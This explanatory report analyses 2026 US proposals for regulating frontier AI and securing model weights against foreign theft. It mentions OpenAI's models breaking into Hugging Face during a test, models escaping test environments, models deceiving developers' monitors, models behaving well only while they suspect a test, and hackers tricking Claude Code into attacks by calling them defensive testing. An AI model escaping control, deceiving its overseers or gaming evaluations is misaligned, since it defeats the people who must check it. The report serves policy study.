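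The trade press quickly noted that this could affect the nuclear work. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted the instruction to "immediately cease" working with the company's technology and recalled the classifier project. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label in September 2026, with one judge dissenting, and that Anthropic was considering its options. That ruling concerns the Pentagon's label, but NNSA belongs to a different department, so the president's order to the agencies matters more for it. It is unclear from public accounts whether NNSA kept testing Claude after February.

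An order against using a company's products should not stop the government from testing them for danger, any more than a ban on buying a firm's cars should stop crash tests. Other parts of the government kept examining and even using Anthropic's models during the dispute, including on classified networks in June. But a classified test requires a copy of the model inside a government system, staff whose managers permit the work, and a developer willing to supply the next version. The president could protect all three with one sentence exempting safety testing from the order. Without NNSA's continued help, Anthropic can keep running the classifier, but the classifier's list of warning signs will date from the red-teaming of much weaker models, and nobody with a clearance will be checking whether newer models need a different list.

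## Deciding when the government may block a model

When the Center or NNSA finds something dangerous in a model, it tells the developer, and the developer decides what to do. No federal law lets either office keep a model off the market. Anthropic proposed such a law in June 2026. By the end of November the company had circulated a draft bill, promised to revise it after an outcry from safety advocates, and asked for a stronger law than it first proposed. The government had also shown in June that it could stop a model without a new law, when its export restrictions led Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

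### The proposal of June 2026

Amodei's June essay set out the principles. Anthropic (2026) published the details alongside it in the *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations that lawmakers could turn into a bill. The Framework is looser than Amodei's comparison to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suggests. The FAA must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. Under the Framework, a developer could release a model as long as it published its own test results, and the agency in charge would step in only if something was wrong. An outside evaluator would regularly review the developer's risk reports, but releases would not have to wait for the review.

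Anthropic recommended the testing and reporting duties outright, but it offered the blocking powers as a range of options and suggested that lawmakers might start with a lighter version. In the essay, Amodei wrote, without that qualification, that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fall short.

The duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in training, and that either take in over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

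The money condition probably exempts more companies than the computing one. If a modern chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, ten thousand of them would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 12 days. At $3 an hour for each chip, the price assumed earlier for the Center's budget, the run would cost about $8 million, which many companies could pay. A newcomer that spends $900 million a year and has few customers could therefore train a model far above the computing threshold and have no obligations to the government.

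Lawmakers could instead set the computing threshold higher and drop the money condition. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, does this by covering any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. California's SB 53 uses the same figure. When Anthropic endorsed that law in 2025, it called the figure an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might not be covered.

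That risk grows as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today will take fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> in three and a half years. Anthropic wants the agency to review the criteria at least once a year, while Hawley and Blumenthal would require Congress to approve any change. Annual review suits a fast-moving technology better, but it also lets officials change the criteria to cover a company they dislike.

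Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on what models can do might eventually replace the one based on computing power. It would measure danger more accurately, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law required testing it. Computing power is a crude measure, but a company knows how much it will use before it starts training.

The Framework covers biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Anthropic chose these risks because they could plausibly cause severe, hard-to-reverse harm in the near term. The Framework does not cover nuclear weapons, although Anthropic has worked with the government on nuclear risks for longer than on those of any other weapon.

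Hawley and Blumenthal's list is much wider and includes serious erosion of civil liberties and competition. A wide list is less likely to miss a new danger, but it also gives an administration more grounds for acting against a developer, so Amodei wants to limit the blocking power to the four risks.

Automated research fits awkwardly among the grounds for blocking a model, because a model that is good at research doesn't hurt anyone directly. To block it, an official would have to argue that it will help build a later model that might hurt people. A court seems unlikely to accept that argument about a model that has not caused harm itself.

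Amodei would accept testing by either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The Framework starts with private evaluators. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to engage an evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, get access to its most capable models, and publish a review that includes any disagreements.

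Private evaluators can pay market salaries, which the Center can't. But a company that chooses its own evaluator has a reason to choose a lenient one, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggests that the government rate the evaluators, or assign highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases. Random assignment is the better safeguard, because evaluators then gain no extra business by being lenient.

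Under the bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, the Energy Department would do the testing, some of it classified, and developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. This would keep developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator and let people with security clearances judge the models' answers, but it would also create more copies of the weights for spies to steal. By contrast, the evaluator in OpenAI's blueprint, published eight days before Anthropic's Framework, cannot block a deployment at all, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

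**When the government may block.** In the fullest option that Anthropic offers, the agency could act on any of four findings:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

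The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

Anthropic lists three ways to keep officials from abusing this power, and lawmakers could combine them. The law could require the agency to sue rather than impose a penalty itself, with temporary measures available in an emergency. It could require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and let developers challenge penalties in court. Or it could allow the agency to act only on the four findings, not on its own assessment of risk.

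That last safeguard conflicts with Anthropic's case for government testing, which rests on officials knowing things that private evaluators don't. Suppose NNSA found in a classified test that a model gave correct advice on a weapon, while the developer and its uncleared evaluator had both judged the model safe. If their paperwork was in order, the agency would have none of the four findings and could not act. Lawmakers could fix this by counting a test by a government laboratory as an evaluation. The Framework comes close to this, since it expresses the hope that government testers will eventually supplement or replace private ones.

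A developer would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The Framework's definition covers theft of the weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases the danger.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which became public weeks after the Framework, shows a gap in this definition. Nobody was hurt, and the intruders were AI agents rather than people trying to steal OpenAI's weights. Unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI's own monitors, the company would probably not have had to report that its models had attacked another business.

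### The draft bill of October

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a bill based on the Framework. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department could not act alone and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model.

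In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, published by the newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) writes that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, which means starting afresh instead of giving weight to their expertise. The judge would also have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, noted that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

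The omission could change the outcome of a case. Suppose that blocking a model would cost its developer $200 million, and that leaving it available carries a 2% chance of a $50 billion disaster. The expected loss from the disaster is $1 billion, five times the cost of the block. A judge following the draft's instructions must consider the $200 million but need not give the $1 billion the same attention. The judge might also decide that a 2% chance is not an "imminent" risk.

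Critics also objected to the draft's rules for evaluators and its limits on states. Evaluators would register with Commerce and certify their own independence, with no licence and no official standards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft would also replace state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

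That last clause had immediate consequences because, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, eight states suing OpenAI were asking for a halt to tests of advanced models until there were adequate safeguards. Anthropic had written in June that Congress should override state law only if the federal regime was at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own Framework. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier AI law, argued that the draft failed that condition because it was weaker than the Framework, and in places weaker than existing state law.

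Most critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced that bill on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. The bill requires standards and licences for evaluators, and lets the government write detailed rules and shut a model down in an emergency. Bullock still thought Anthropic's draft was "pretty reasonable" and better than FRONTIER on evaluators' access to information. He also gave the best defence of the draft's weakest parts, in remarks quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He observed that rule-writing and emergency shutdown are the powers that a president with a grudge against one AI company could most easily abuse.

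Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft was a translation of the June ideas and did not include everything the company wanted. He compared the court procedure with how officials handle urgent workplace dangers. He also pointed to two additions made after the summer's incidents. One would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release. The other would require developers to report any model that broke out of its test environment and got into outside systems, which would cover a case like Hugging Face.

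The comparison with workplace safety supports the critics more than it supports Cimino. As thezvi notes, a labour official facing imminent danger can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer, and the argument comes after the danger has stopped. Anthropic's June Framework allowed for something similar, with temporary measures that lapse if a court does not uphold them, so the company could fix this by returning to that text. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the wording on state law, and Stanciuc (2026) reported the reversal in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

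### Two cases from 2026

The guards against favouritism matter to Anthropic because the administration has already acted against it twice. In February the Pentagon moved to label it a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military use of Claude, and an appeals court has since upheld the label. In June the government placed export restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic halted access to both models on 12 June, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

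The June safeguards would not have applied to either decision, because they bind only the agency that enforces the new testing law. The Pentagon acted as a buyer of software, and the June restrictions were imposed under export law. Anthropic could therefore have lost its customers for 19 days even with a perfect record with its evaluators.

The Pentagon's label would have failed under the guards. The Framework says that no developer may be penalized for reasons unrelated to its evaluation record or its models' dangerous abilities, and the Pentagon's complaint was about contract terms. But no government would accept a law that dictates which suppliers its military trusts, so lawmakers could at most limit how much such a label affects contractors' other work.

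The export restrictions would have been a closer case. Commerce would have had to make one of the four findings and then go to court. The rule on equal treatment would have helped Anthropic, since more than 100 security specialists wrote that month that its models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good. If rival models of similar ability stayed on the market, Commerce would have had to explain why only Anthropic's should be withdrawn. Anthropic's public warnings about the dangers of this class of model would have helped Commerce.

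The October draft went further and forbade every other agency to suspend a model. That looks like a direct response to the events of June, but Cimino also said that the new power would not replace export controls or the government's other national-security powers. If both statements hold, Commerce could still restrict the export of a model, and lawyers would argue over whether a restriction that takes a model offline counts as suspending it. Congress would need to settle that in the text. Otherwise officials could still use export controls to stop a model quickly, without going through the new law's slower, more careful process.

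The Framework also gives nobody a way to challenge the agency for not seeking a penalty against a favoured competitor, though a developer could challenge a penalty against itself. Some of this favouritism would come to light if the agency had to publish its reasons whenever an evaluator reports a serious risk and the agency decides not to act.

Several critics thought the experience had shaped the draft. Hashim called it the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch" that was now protecting itself. That is a fair reading, but the company's fear is also reasonable. The June episode showed that the government already has an improvised power to block models, with no published test and no deadline. Anthropic's best argument for a law is that a defined power would be safer for everyone than the current one.

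### The five principles of November

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei extended the proposal from the release of a model to the whole process of building one. The table compares the three versions.

| | June Framework | October draft bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that can justify a block | Biology, cyberattack, loss of control, automated research | Biology, cyberattack, loss of control | Biology, cyberattack, loss of control, national security |
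| Evaluators | Hired by the developer; licences optional | Registered with Commerce; no licence | Government agencies or licensed private bodies, plus evaluators inside each company |
| What the government can stop | Releases and, in extreme cases, models already in use | Releases and internal use | Releases, training and internal use |
| Level of danger required | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | Imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured | Unacceptable risk, or abilities that outrun safety measures |
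| State laws | Stay unless federal law is very strong | Partly overridden | Stay in most areas, with federal law as a minimum |

**Assessment before training and internal use.** Developers would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists the subjects as alignment (whether the model does what its makers intend), monitoring and security. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test inside OpenAI, so an assessment at release would have come too late. Before training begins there is no model to test, so the developer can only estimate the new model's abilities from earlier ones and show that its own defences are ready. An evaluator can check the defences, but the estimate will sometimes be badly wrong.

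Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could stop a release, a training run or internal use. Mynavi News reports that the government would need clear procedures for blocking them. The proposal drops the unlicensed evaluators and the billion-dollar threshold of the October draft, six weeks after that draft leaked.

**Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the access an employee has, an arrangement modeled on bank supervision. Supervisors who see a bank's books all year notice things that an annual visit would miss, and an evaluator who can read internal messages may learn of a worrying result before the company has decided how to describe it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both volunteered to do this, but thezvi reports that neither has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because the companies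 have trade secrets to protect. If willing companies fall short, an unwilling one will do worse, so a law would have to list what evaluators may see. Evaluators who work with the same people for years may also come to share their view of what is normal, a familiar problem in banking.

Under one proposal, a developer that trains a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

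A simple model shows what such a wait does. Suppose that building the next generation takes *D* days of work with the old model's help, and that the new model makes the work *s* times faster. During a wait of *w* days the researchers carry on with the old model, and afterwards they switch. The next generation then takes

*T* = *w* + (*D* − *w*) ÷ *s*

days, as long as *w* is shorter than *D*. With *D* assumed to be 120 days, the results are as follows.

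| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 60 days | 67 days | 90 days | 105 days |
| 10 times | 12 days | 25 days | 66 days | 93 days |
| 100 times | 1 day | 15 days | 61 days | 90 days |

Even with the wait, the next generation never takes longer than the 120 days it would take with the old model. The wait only reduces the time the developer saves by using the new one. A 14-day wait hardly matters when the speed-up is modest, but when the speed-up is enormous, the length of the wait almost entirely determines the pace. A 90-day rule then allows about four generations a year and a 14-day rule about 26. Amodei likens the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which is apt because the rule has the most effect when progress is fastest.

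The rule has weaknesses that the arithmetic leaves out. A developer could release many small improvements, none of which counts as "much more capable". Safety research and capability research overlap, so some of the exempt work would improve the next model. If the company sells access to the new model during the wait, customers abroad could use it for their own AI research while the company is still barred from doing so.

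A regulator could block the training or deployment of a model that passes certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He proposes no figures for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency such as the Center.

A computing cap is easy to check but stops safe models as readily as dangerous ones. The kind of limit Amodei wants depends on measuring both what a model can do and whether its intentions are sound, and only the first has good tests. UK AISI can count how often a model completes a simulated attack. Nobody has a comparable score for intentions, and a capable model might behave well only while it suspects a test. In practice, the agency would probably tie the limits to things it can inspect, such as how well a company protects its weights and how quickly it notices misuse. Those are worth requiring,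 but a company could meet all of them without understanding its model.

### Promises and legal duties

Amodei welcomed the September White House Accord, in which six companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he argued promises are not enough because one company that breaks them can endanger the public.

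The Accord and the Framework set many of the same expectations for companies but differ in the consequences for failing to meet them. Under the Framework, a developer that skipped an evaluation or failed to report an incident would face fines that grow with repeated violations and with its global revenue. Intentionally false statements about safety would be illegal, and employers could not punish employees for reporting problems to the government. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that stopped cooperating would face at most embarrassment if others found out.

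Voluntary restraint also puts the companies that practise it at a disadvantage. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google broke no promise, but a company can't hold back for long if its competitors don't. Amodei relies partly on a "race to the top", in which good practices attract talented staff and rivals copy them. That may work for easy practices, such as publishing a safety report, but it is much less likely to persuade a company to give up three months.

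### Capture, and who checks the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objected within hours that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut out newer competitors. The exemption for smaller developers addresses only part of this objection.

The burden is heaviest for companies just above the threshold. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 4% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million and 0.04% at one that earns $50 billion. A growing company might even hold back its research spending to stay under the threshold. The cost is real but modest beside the billion dollars such a company is spending anyway.

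The October draft would have made it harder for courts, states and other agencies to stop any frontier developer, including Anthropic. This supports the suspicion that Anthropic wanted to protect itself, rather than Le Pogam's suspicion, because nothing in the draft would have kept competitors out of the market. Anthropic has since moved away from most of these proposals, and Amodei now also wants to leave civil liability intact, so a company that obeyed the safety rules could still be sued for carelessness. These changes suggest that Anthropic wanted more than its own protection.

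Le Pogam also complained that Amodei writes at length about keeping AI under control and says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The complaint is unfair to the June proposal, which lists many such controls, but it is stronger against the November one. There, the agency would set the thresholds, extend the waiting period and decide what counts as matching progress in safety, which gives it far more discretion than the four findings did. Amodei wrote in June that regulators often lack the information to make the right trade-offs. Because the Center's leaders answer informally to the White House, the June controls need to be restored in a form that fits the new powers. Publishing each threshold before anyone applies it would be a start.

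### Too slow and too weak

Hashim objects that the October draft would freeze weak rules in place when AI may soon advance quickly. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive next year.

Timing is a problem for the other versions too. In September Amodei feared that AI agents acting together might seize the whole internet in six months to a year, between March and September 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January and that their leaders have joined calls for a law. Even if Congress passed a bill and the president signed it by the end of April, which would be remarkably fast, the Framework's six months for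 hiring evaluators would end in late October, so the new agency would start work after the period that worries Amodei most.

He can reply that his forecast may be too early, as some of Anthropic's others have been, and that the voluntary measures cover part of the gap. But the objection does affect how the law should be designed. A law that will arrive late should let the agency update its rules, which the October draft did not allow, and should include an emergency order that works from the first day.

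Representative Greg Casar thinks that slowing down is not enough and wants to outlaw AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi asks how Amodei would know, and whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. The second question is fair, because Amodei's first reason would not apply if every relevant country observed the pause.

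A ban would still require testing, because somebody would have to decide which systems are too powerful to control, preferably before a company finishes building them. That takes the same experts, access to training runs and power to stop them. Casar and Amodei disagree about where to set the limit and whether anyone may ever exceed it, but both of their laws would depend on an office that can tell when a model has reached it.

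thezvi's other worry is about enforcement. The large companies already test their models and publish reports, and a company that wants to can write a report that satisfies the law and reveals little. He says that Anthropic has already written one document for California's law alongside its own separate safety policy. Embedded evaluators are the best answer in the proposal, because they can compare the report with what they saw.

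### The race with China

According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump has used the danger of China catching up to argue for lighter rules, and he rejected the September call to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese state media also rejected the call, and the Global Times described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development and protect an American monopoly.

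The table above shows that if each new model doubles the speed of research, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days adds roughly 30 to 45 days to each generation, or four to six months over four generations. Amodei puts the American lead at six to 12 months at most, so a six-month delay could use up all of it. This assumes that Chinese developers get the same speed-up and accept no delay themselves.

Amodei's reply is to slow China down as well. He wants to combine domestic rules with "strong export controls blocking the shipment of chips and semiconductor equipment to China", a block on Chinese use of foreign data centres, and better protection against theft and copying. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) names three bills he supports for this purpose: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act.

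The domestic rules would therefore be acceptable only if the other measures work, and so far chips have continued to reach China. If Congress passed the waiting period but not the export bills, the United States would accept the delay without the protection. Passing only the export bills would give Amodei more time, with no guarantee that anyone used it for safety. The strength of his position depends on Congress treating the two as one package, but it usually votes on them separately.

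Theft could undo the plan even if Congress passed all of it. A developer gains nothing by waiting 90 days to use its best model if a foreign laboratory steals the weights in the first week and starts using them immediately.

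## Protecting a lab's models from theft by a foreign state

A foreign intelligence service targeting an American AI lab can copy its models' weights, learn the unpublished methods used to produce them, or recruit an employee to hand over either. It can also open an account and use the models as any customer would. Each approach requires different defences, so a lab that is well protected against one may still be vulnerable to another.

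### How a state could get at a lab's models

A state gains the most by copying a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The nonprofit research institution RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods of attack, from cracking passwords to a military takeover of the building. A thief with the weights still needs chips and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but can sometimes work out the architecture from the weights. Once the thief can run the model, the developer can't refuse a request, read a conversation or close an account.

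The best-known cases of AI models getting out were leaks rather than thefts by states. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. These were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, and both leaked from people outside the company who had received the files legitimately. A theft by a state is much less likely to become public. Many national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never been made public.

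A spy can steal an algorithmic secret without copying any large file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen may be enough. It also reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months, which is a factor of 2<sup>12/8</sup>, or about 2.8, per year. A Chinese developer that learned a year's worth of an American lab's methods would therefore gain roughly as much as from nearly tripling its supply of chips, which export controls are supposed to prevent.

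Hackers have stolen this kind of material before. In Operation Aurora, which Google disclosed in 2010 and traced to China, they reached the trade secrets of Google and other American companies. According to RAND, they got in by targeted phishing, sending fake messages to chosen employees. The same method could work on someone with access to a lab's research code.

An employee can steal from a lab without breaking in. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the computing systems on which Google trains AI. Prosecutors said he had pasted material into the notes application on his company laptop, turned it into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account while setting up a company in China. Ding was pursuing his own business, but a state can also plant someone in a lab. Anthropic reported in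 August 2025 that North Koreans had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies under false identities. They were earning money for the regime, but a spy could use the same method to get hired at a lab.

Distillation requires only a customer's access to a model. A developer asks another company's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so a check on individual accounts could easily miss it. The developer gets a model that imitates Claude on the subjects it asked about, but does not get Claude's weights. Anthropic has a commercial reason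 to complain, since the imitations compete with Claude.

State hackers can also use a lab's model to attack others. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The hackers split the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, though some of the passwords it reported finding did not work. The company published few technical details, so outsiders could not check much of the account.

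Taking weights or algorithmic secrets is theft from the lab, whether a hacker or an employee does it. The hackers who used Claude Code stole from other organisations, not from Anthropic. Distillation is harder to classify. RAND included "mimicry" of the weights in the scope of its study and listed distillation among the 38 methods, but the copier never enters the lab's systems, so better data-centre security doesn't prevent it. Anthropic can only look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts.

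Anthropic could detect the distillation and the hacking because both took place on its own servers. It would have seen neither if the same people had held the weights. This makes weight theft the most serious of these threats, even though the best-documented cases of state involvement are of the other threats.

### What it takes to stop a leading state

RAND sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources and defined a security level (SL) for each. A lab at a given level can probably stop the matching group and all weaker ones.

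| Level | Attackers the lab can probably stop | Examples of what it needs |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Standard commercial security products, a second step at login |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access to the weights, and only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
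| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Output limits built into hardware, encryption of the weights while the model runs; four layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Weights stored with no connection to the outside, protection equivalent to Top Secret; eight layers |

A criminal group that meets a hard target usually moves on to an easier one, but a state that wants a frontier model has only a few labs to choose from and can keep trying for years. The strongest attacker RAND describes can spend up to $1 billion on a single operation and intercept communications.

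Suppose, for illustration, that a criminal group gets past any one layer in the table a tenth of the time, and a leading state half the time. Two layers would cut the criminal group's chances to 1 in 100 but leave the state a 1 in 4 chance. The state's chance would fall to 1 in 16 with four layers and 1 in 256 with eight. The true odds would be worse for the lab, because these figures assume the layers are independent. Real layers rarely are, since one corrupt administrator may be able to switch off several.

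From level 4, the lab also has to stop trusting much of its own equipment. RAND assumes that a state can exploit many unknown software flaws, so at the most critical points RAND would accept only protections built into hardware. Its experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted even during use, but in 2024 they thought it was not yet ready for production.

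The experts agreed much less about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND offered its lists as a starting point for security teams, not as a standard, so a company's claim to be at SL3 is a self-assessment unless outsiders have checked it.

In 2024 RAND called level 5 "currently not possible", because nobody could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products. Nevo, who led the RAND study, later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against such an attacker. He proposed starting with small pilot centres that run finished models and building full-size ones later.

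RAND has since worked out a design for the smaller task of running trained models. According to its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a level 5 facility for this is possible today with proven technology. Devices called data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, separate the parts of the building, and engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components. The operator has to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on entry. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Anthropic could not run its ordinary business from such a building, because it updates its products constantly and serves customers over the internet.

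The design also does not protect models during training. A training run produces usable weights long before it ends, and it spreads them over thousands of chips while researchers keep intervening. Even if a lab moved its finished model into a level 5 building, the model would already have spent months in a much less secure one.

Others are trying to write down what level 5 requires. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of such a standard, published in May. A task force of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, chip suppliers and national-security leaders, has been working towards the same goal, according to the Institute for Security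 and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. A standard would let a buyer or a regulator compare labs, but someone still has to implement it.

### What Anthropic claims to stop

Anthropic introduced its current security standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The level refers to Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it had not established that Opus 4 needed the stronger protection, but could no longer rule it out.

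The standard consists of more than 100 controls. Two people must approve any access to the weights, and employees' computers run only software that the company has approved. Anthropic's plans, published the previous October, included regular sweeps for listening devices and files of fake weights to attract intruders. An alarm on a fake file is especially useful because nobody has a legitimate reason to open it.

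Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. A footnote to the announcement, quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, excludes sophisticated insiders and nearly all attacks by states from the threats the controls are meant to stop. Anthropic claims to stop a state only if it uses "non-novel attack chains", meaning known techniques in known combinations. It makes no such claim about a state that finds a new method or recruits a skilled employee, and any leading intelligence service can be expected to do both.

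In the same month, Anthropic narrowed its claim about insiders. The claim had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but on 14 May 2025 the company extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, according to the list of changes on its website (Anthropic 2026). It called this a minor revision. Anthropic may just have been more candid about what it could do, but it also declared that it met a standard it had just made easier. The standard now offers less protection against insiders than RAND's level 3, although both are numbered 3.

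The current version of Anthropic's scaling policy, the voluntary document that sets out its safety commitments, gives less weight to fixed standards. Earlier versions required stronger safeguards once a model crossed a certain threshold of ability. Since a complete rewrite in February 2026, the company has published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals, and Risk Reports, which estimate the danger from all its deployed models. One of the roadmap's goals was to start "moonshot" research projects to find much stronger forms of information security. In April Anthropic reported that it had started them and set more detailed goals for the work.

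Outsiders can hold a company to a published goal more easily than to a private one. But the company can still rewrite a published goal, and a research project doesn't protect models until it succeeds. In April Anthropic also clarified that it remained free to pause development even where the policy did not require a pause. It made a choice of this kind in the autumn, when it decided to delay a training run.

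### Slowing the copy down

Anthropic's most distinctive control limits how fast data can leave its secure computers. RAND estimated that frontier models take up terabytes of storage, so a thief would have to move a great deal of data to copy one over a network. Unusual flows can also alert a lab to a possible theft. In 2025 Anthropic described its limits as preliminary, and expected eventually to make them so tight that a thief could hardly finish before someone noticed.

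The time needed to copy a file of *S* bytes over a connection that carries *r* bits a second is

*t* = 8*S* ÷ *r*

because there are eight bits in a byte. For one terabyte (10<sup>12</sup> bytes) at 10 megabits a second, that is 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>7</sup> = 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days. The last column of the table assumes that the thief first compresses the model to a quarter of its size by storing each number less precisely, which usually costs some quality. The Mistral model that leaked in 2024 was a compressed version of this kind.

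| Outgoing rate | One terabyte | Compressed to 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |

The limit only delays a theft, so its value depends on how quickly the lab reacts. If the security team needs a week to notice and trace an unusual transfer, the limit has to be below about 13 megabits a second for the full model and about 3 for the compressed one. At a gigabit a second, a thief would finish copying the full model in about two hours, before most teams had begun to respond.

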